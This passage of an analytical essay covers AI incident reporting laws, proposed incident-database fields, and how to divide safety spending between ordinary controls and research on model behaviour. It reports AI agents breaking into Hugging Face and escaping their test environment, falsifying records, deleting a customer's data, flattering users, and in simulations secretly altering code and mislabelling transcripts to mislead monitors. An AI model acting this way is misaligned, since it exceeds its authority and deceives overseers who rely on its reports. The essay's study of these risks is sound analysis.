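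More accurate counts require better incident reports. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a plan for insuring AI agents, warns against ending an analysis at "the chatbot hallucinated", because a poisoned dataset and a badly written system prompt need different repairs. It recommends that investigators also examine the organization's decisions, including whether its routines had made over-reliance on the technology normal. Sidhu and colleagues propose keeping records of changes to a system after its release, changes in its permissions, and the risks that managers had assumed were acceptable.

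Many organizations would struggle to write such a report. In a 2026 poll by ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and secure computer systems, 42 percent of respondents were confident that their organization could investigate a serious AI incident and explain it to leaders or regulators, and only 11 percent were completely confident.

New laws require some reporting, mostly of severe harm. Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act covers "serious incidents" with high-risk AI systems, such as a death, serious damage to property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights. The company that provides the system has 2 days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days to report a death, and 15 days for other cases. The 2024 Act set a start date of August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk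 systems, so reporting will probably begin later.

Like the OECD's definition, Article 73 covers indirect harm. But the provider must file the report, while the customer is often responsible for the missing control. Omnilert could report that its software had raised a false alarm without knowing that a principal might overlook the cancellation. The short deadlines make sense for warning others, but they come long before anyone understands the cause. The NTSB published its report on the Tempe crash the year after it happened.

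The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which developers can choose to sign, goes further by calling for a root cause analysis of serious incidents. The analysis covers the model outputs that led to the incident and what contributed to them, including any failure of the safeguards. This would help identify new failure mechanisms, but it is less likely to reveal how long a customer had left a database without a separate backup.

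California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, has a narrower scope. Sidhu and colleagues list four kinds of "critical safety incident" that developers must report:

- someone steals, changes or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
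- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

Developers have 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act now uses the same definition. An earlier version set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

The clause on deception is the only one of the four that doesn't require actual harm, so it could cover some near misses. It excludes behaviour in tests designed to provoke deception. ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking, so the agents' falsified records might count, but only if they made a catastrophe materially more likely. The loss of control over those agents would not count under the loss-of-control clause, because nobody was hurt. The PocketOS deletion and the Kenwood alert fall far outside the law. These omissions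 make sense in a law about catastrophes, but the resulting reports will include very few incidents in which an ordinary business's use of AI exposed an old weakness.

### Five fields a database could add

A public database could collect some of the missing evidence without waiting for a law. The table lists five proposed fields, with the entries for the PocketOS deletion.

| Field | What the editor records | Entry for PocketOS |
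|---|---|---|
| Control | Which control should have stopped the harm, and whether it was missing, broken or bypassed | A delay before deletion, missing for commands sent by programs |
| Age | Whether the defect came before the AI system, with it or after it | Before |
| Earlier harm | Any harm or near harm from the same defect without the AI | Unknown |
| Comparison | How often people or older software make the same mistake in the same job | Unknown |
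| Repair | What changed afterwards, in the model or the organization, and who confirmed it | Railway now delays these deletions by 48 hours, by its own account |

Each entry would also need a "known" or "potential" label, as in the Goals, Methods and Failures scheme, and a note of who supplied the evidence. An incident with several defects would need a separate row for each, so the PocketOS incident would have one row for the delay, one for the backups and one for the token.

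The age field matters most, because no current scheme has it and a single fact can often fill it, such as a software release date or an old page of documentation. It would also separate pre-existing defects from weaknesses that arrived with the AI, as at Kenwood and in Uber's self-driving group. The comparison field would stay empty for most incidents, but readers would at least see that nobody has established whether the AI made the mistake more often than a person would.

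Editors could begin with about 100 incidents that have an official investigation, a court record or a detailed post-mortem, and have two people fill in the fields separately. If they often disagreed about a defect's age, that field would need a better definition before anyone used it for counting. If they agreed, and 40 of the 100 were joint failures, the estimate would be 40%, with a sampling margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way. It would apply only to well-documented incidents, which tend to be the severe ones. To learn about the rest, a regulator or an insurer could ask a random sample of companies to fill in the same fields for their most recent AI incident, whether or not it had reached the news.

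## Where safety money should go

Better incident records would show how often old defects contribute to AI harm, but companies and governments would still have to decide how to spend their safety money. One simple argument goes straight from the counts to the budget:

1. Most recorded AI incidents involve a defect that the organization already had.
2. Ordinary controls, such as permission limits and separate backups, would have prevented most of these incidents.
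3. The controls are cheap, and engineers understand them well.
4. Safety money should therefore go to these controls first, ahead of research on how models behave.

Spending safety money on ordinary software safeguards is appealing. PocketOS would have kept its data if Railway had delayed one deletion by 48 hours, and building that delay requires no new AI research.

### Would ordinary controls have worked?

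Nobody has established that most incidents involve old defects, because no database records a defect's age. At Kenwood High School and at Uber, much of the weakness arrived with the AI system. But a defect's age matters less for budgeting than for diagnosis. A cancellation message that a principal can miss needs the same repair however old the weakness is. The argument works about as well if "old defect" is replaced with "organizational weakness", and Kenwood, PocketOS and the Hugging Face break-in all fit that version. EchoLeak fits less well, because its discoverers believe that no customer setting would have prevented it.

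There is good evidence that ordinary controls would have stopped most AI incidents so far. The National Cyber Security Centre found that standard practice would have prevented nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it had seen, and METR thinks routine monitoring could have caught all 44 agent incidents it listed.

The same controls may not work next year, because many depend on an opponent being slow or a person paying attention. A yearly search for exposed keys protects a company only while attackers need years to find one. OpenAI closed the route its agents had used in early July, and within days the agents found another.

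Some controls hold up better, such as a 48-hour delay on deletions, which works the same way however clever the agent that asked for the deletion. But software has to enforce the delay, and OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment through previously unknown software flaws.

Anthropic also has limits to its confidence in its controls against misalignment, a model's tendency to act against what its developer or user intends. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), the company considers catastrophic harm "likely to be mitigated" if it knows about the misalignment or if the misalignment appears only in certain contexts. It considers mitigation only "somewhat likely" if the misalignment is pervasive and Anthropic has not discovered it.

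### Why cheap controls stay unbuilt

Railway already delayed deletions made through its dashboard, so it knew how to build the control that PocketOS needed. Uber had paid for a control that let managers review recordings of the people who supervised its test cars, but the managers "rarely did so", according to NTSB findings quoted in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024). If a cheap, familiar control is still missing after years, a lack of knowledge is probably not the main obstacle.

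In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give an economic explanation for why companies neglect safety. American meatpackers, mines and steamboat companies once did so because other people bore much of the cost, and because customers and workers found it hard to tell a safe company from a dangerous one. Regulation ended this neglect by making companies pay for the harm they caused.

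AI incidents often harm people other than those who could have prevented them. At Kenwood, a student suffered the consequences of a badly designed alert system. When PocketOS lost its data, car rental companies had to rebuild their bookings, though they had no say in how Railway handled deletions. Organizations also have less reason to add controls because people notice the work a control slows down more readily than the incidents it prevents. If this explanation is right, a government might prevent more harm by paying for inspections, or by making it easier to sue, than by paying for the controls themselves.

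Narayanan and Kapoor think markets often supply the incentive for safety without much help. Their example is self-driving cars, where Waymo, which has been cautious, leads the field, while Cruise had its licence revoked and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. But these are only a few companies, and investigators can usually trace a crash to a particular car. As Narayanan and Kapoor point out, it is much harder to attribute harm to a social media feed.

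GPT-4o's flattery was closer to the social media case, because it is hard to link one person's crisis to one update. Public complaints got the worst version withdrawn, but OpenAI's chief executive said its replacement was still too sycophantic.

### An invented example of expected loss

Even if ordinary controls would have prevented every incident on record, the largest risk might be something that has never happened. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 100 routine AI incidents a year and each costs $1 million. The yearly loss is $100 million. Suppose also that AI could cause a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. Its expected yearly loss is that cost multiplied by the yearly probability:

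| Yearly probability of catastrophe | Expected loss per year | Compared with routine incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $1 billion | Ten times as much |
| 1 in 10,000 | $100 million | The same |
| 1 in 100,000 | $10 million | A tenth as much |

We can't tell which row is right by counting past incidents. A decade without a catastrophe is almost as likely at a yearly probability of 1 in 1,000 (99 percent) as at 1 in 100,000 (99.99 percent).

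The table also leaves out how much each dollar reduces either risk, which matters more for a budget than the size of the risks. Suppose that $10 million spent on controls would prevent 30 of the 100 routine incidents in a year, saving $30 million. For $10 million of research on model behaviour to save as much in a year, it would have to lower the catastrophe's probability by:

- 3 percent if the probability is 1 in 1,000 (to about 1 in 1,031)
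- 30 percent if the probability is 1 in 10,000
- an impossible amount if the probability is 1 in 100,000, because removing the risk completely would save only $10 million

The first controls a country buys usually prevent more incidents than later ones. If the next $10 million spent on controls prevents only 10 more incidents, research would do equally well by lowering a 1-in-1,000 probability by 1 percent. Someone who puts controls first should therefore move some money to research before every possible control is in place.

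The two kinds of spending also overlap. If the controls that prevent 30 routine incidents also cut a 1-in-1,000 catastrophe risk by 10 percent, they save another $100 million. Reducing the catastrophe risk would then be the best reason to buy them. Research into why agents go beyond their tasks could also prevent some routine deletions.

No one has measured the real equivalents of these figures, and the effect of research is the hardest to estimate. A company can count deletions before and after it adds a confirmation step, but it can't observe a small fall in the chance of something that has never happened.

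### Can anyone estimate the probability?

Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of calculation. They argue that a sound probability needs either similar past events, such as the crashes that car insurers use, or a precise model, as in poker. AI catastrophes have neither, and forecasters' guesses often differ by orders of magnitude. In the invented example, a hundredfold difference would reverse the answer.

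Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that more research could settle the question. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further measurements resolved the uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore spend money on gathering evidence and on measures that help whatever the probability turns out to be.

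This is good advice when such measures exist. When they don't, a funder who won't name a probability still has to choose. In the example, a funder who buys the first $10 million of controls instead of research that would cut the catastrophe's probability by 3 percent is acting as if that probability were below 1 in 1,000. The funder might as well state that assumption so that other people can dispute it.

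### The case for spending on deployment

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) restate their view that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it, so safety work should concentrate on deployment. Many of the limits on an AI system should be outside the system, where it cannot remove them by improving its own design.

Most of these limits in the original essay come from other fields. One is least privilege, a computer security principle that means giving a program only the access its task requires. The essay also recommends making actions reversible and adding circuit breakers that stop a system when it crosses a preset threshold. It argues that requiring a person to approve every action would help little, because either the person starts approving actions without checking them, or a competitor that skips the step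 wins the business.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that developers can prevent misuse by training models to refuse. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no way to distinguish a marketer from a fraudster. More information about the user would help, but providing it would require broad access to private data, which violates least privilege. EchoLeak shows the danger of such access, since Copilot could leak company secrets only because it could read them. Narayanan and Kapoor don't oppose alignment training, which they credit with making models' output less harmful and less biased.

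The argument is convincing for misuse but weaker for the agents that broke into Hugging Face. They had no malicious user, and many wrote that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They did not need more context to recognize the problem, so better training might have helped.

The break-in also seems to conflict with the claim that risks arise at deployment. OpenAI was only testing the agents, most of which ran on an unreleased model, yet they harmed another company. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that running agents on a connected network counts as deployment, and that a second barrier outside the model would probably have stopped the agents. That reply supports their advice about external limits, but it means a laboratory has to apply those limits well before releasing a model.

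Raji and Dobbe also look outside the model, using case studies that match three problems from an influential 2016 AI safety research agenda to real events. For "safe exploration", or learning without causing harm, they chose the Tempe crash and a fatal 2016 crash involving Tesla's Autopilot. The Tesla's driver could override the system but was not prepared to act in time. Raji and Dobbe conclude that in both crashes the safety feature existed but people failed to engage with it.

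Their example for "scalable oversight", the problem of checking systems that take a lot of time or money to evaluate, is a cancer treatment adviser based on IBM's Watson. The M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million on it over five years. Privacy laws kept the developers from using patient records, so they relied on medical guidelines and journal articles. A better model would not have supplied the missing records. When the project ended, no physician was confident enough to use the adviser on patients.

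Raji and Dobbe want safety researchers to pay more attention to engineering practice, real deployments and the people a system affects. They write that reports on many failures of deployed systems "hardly ever" attribute the failure to a technological malfunction. However, they chose only a few cases, all from before companies widely used AI agents. Their Uber example also weakens the simple argument about budgets, because a company can buy a control, such as a recording system, and then not use it. Some of the money has to pay people to watch the recordings and someone to check that they do.

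### The case for research on model behaviour

Ordinary controls are a good investment when people know which ones are sufficient. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody knows this for loss of control, the risk that AI systems escape human authority. Cotra helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in and wrote the paper in a personal capacity. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine its overseers. Laboratories publish alignment test results, but training may just have taught the models to do well on those tests.

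Lynch, Hughes and colleagues give examples of what such research can find. In simulations of high-stakes work, AI agents secretly changed code, helped users commit fraud, and mislabelled transcripts to influence later outcomes. The mislabelling is a problem for anyone who pays for monitoring, because AI models now do much of that work. Anthropic used Claude to search its transcripts after the July incidents, and METR's investigators used OpenAI's model to read the agents' records. If the model reading the logs is unreliable, the monitoring is too. But researchers designed the simulations to be difficult, so the results do not show how often agents do such things in ordinary use.

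A company can set up separate backups fairly quickly after it hears about PocketOS, but research into how training shapes a model's behaviour may take years. If funders wait for incident counts to justify that research, the results may come too late.

In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) treats the disagreement as one about how hard AI safety is. If it mainly requires operational excellence and people who care about it, he thinks Anthropic has some faults to fix but could succeed. If the problems go well beyond that, he thinks things look "rather grim for everyone". Ordinary controls are a large part of operational excellence, but they would help much less with a model whose aims nobody knows how to check.

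### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In its August report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its July models as low. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gives METR's assessment. METR's best guess is that Anthropic is right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR calls the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and is not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk.

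This was a fairly light review, based only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions.

AI models' limited capability is a protection, but every leading laboratory is working to make its models more capable. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

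The official ratings have started to change too. In March, METR (2026) judged the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 to be very low but not negligible. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic raised its own rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". It adds that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, meaning the models score too high for the tests to measure further progress.

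The invented example treated the probability of catastrophe as fixed. If it started at 1 in 100,000 and doubled every year, it would pass 1 in 10,000 in the fourth year and 1 in 1,000 in the seventh. A funder who looked only at the first year would put all the money into ordinary controls. The real probability may not rise smoothly. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its report that capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale".

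Some of the money should go to ordinary controls such as monitoring, as well as to research. Jurkovic and colleagues also concluded, from examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Better monitoring would help even if the models turned out to be well aligned.

### What each kind of spender should buy

There are few reliable public figures on how companies and laboratories divide their safety budgets, so it is hard to say how far current spending is from any recommended split. The table sorts possible purchases by the belief needed to justify them, either that most future harm will come from organizational weaknesses or that the greatest danger is the behaviour of the models.

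| Who is spending | Worth buying on either belief | Mainly worth it if organizations are the problem | Mainly worth it if models are the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company that uses AI | Narrow permissions, delayed deletion, separate backups, logs | Updating old documents, retraining staff | Its own behaviour tests for each new model |
| A laboratory that builds AI | Several barriers around tests, stored transcripts, outside investigators | Safer default settings, help for customers | Interpretability, studies of how training changes behaviour |
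| A government or foundation | Incident reporting, independent investigation, protection for whistleblowers | Open models, more competition | Licences for powerful models, long-term alignment research |

For a company that uses AI, the simple argument is mostly right. The company can't retrain the model, and what it is most likely to lose is its own or its customers' data. Restricting access and making actions reversible protect that data against agents, tired employees and intruders. The company should also keep its own logs of what agents do, because an AI supplier may delete its copy after a month.

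The company can also influence model behaviour through its choice of products, without doing any research. The same model may overstep its task far more often in one coding tool than in another. A company running a power grid or a hospital has more reason to test models itself, because one failure there could do far more harm than the loss of a database.

The argument is much weaker for laboratories, because they create the new mechanisms, which outsiders rarely have the access to study. Laboratories should therefore pay for work that their customers can't do, such as interpretability, which studies what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported slowing some of their reinforcement learning to improve safety, a sacrifice that may not appear in a safety budget.

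Laboratories also neglect ordinary controls. Anthropic's cybersecurity tests had an open internet connection because of a misunderstanding with a supplier. According to the blog post on its August report, the report also disclosed a gap in the classifiers that screen for chemical and biological dangers, which Anthropic didn't notice for eleven months. Missing a fault in a filter is a common failure, but this one could have led to unusually serious harm.

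Stored transcripts and outside investigators have already proved useful at Anthropic. The company came across transcripts it had kept that revealed its fourth break-in while it was assembling records to share with METR.

METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) argues that periodically assessing a whole company is a more promising way to find misalignment risks than assessing a single model when it goes on sale. The Hugging Face break-in supports this, since most of the agents ran on a model that was not on sale.

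An investigation is less useful if the investigators can't publish their evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative about the pace of Anthropic's research, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean that readers have to trust METR's judgment. Cotra argues that published evidence lets competitors copy what works and lets outside scientists judge the evaluators. A laboratory or foundation that pays for an investigation should therefore agree beforehand on what the investigators may publish.

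Governments and foundations should mostly avoid paying for controls that companies have good reason to buy themselves. Their money can do more where the benefits are spread widely, as with a survey of randomly chosen companies about their latest AI incidents, or research that any laboratory could use. Narayanan and Kapoor list several "no regret" policies of this kind, including incident reporting rules, early warning systems and more technical expertise in government. They also recommend more funding for research on AI risks, and see it as an area where people with opposing views can compromise.

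Some of their critics agree with much of this. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, rejects their comparison with earlier technologies but says their policy conclusions may be correct, though for nearly the opposite reason. It argues that because AI is so unusual, the West must not slow down its defences while its adversaries improve their attacks.

The agreement does not extend to policies that reduce one danger but increase another. Narayanan and Kapoor favour open models and more competition, so that no single failure affects everyone and defenders have good tools. They acknowledge that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Licensing powerful models might help contain such an AI but would leave fewer companies in the market. According to a summary by Stephen Downes, who disagrees with him, Kapoor has since argued against "extraordinary" government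 interventions in general, partly because they restrict people who did not cause the harm.

A government that is unsure which danger is greater could start with the choice that is easier to undo. It can repeal a licensing rule, but it can't recall an open model after thousands of people have downloaded it. Repealing the rule may not undo all its effects, though, because smaller competitors may have closed by then.
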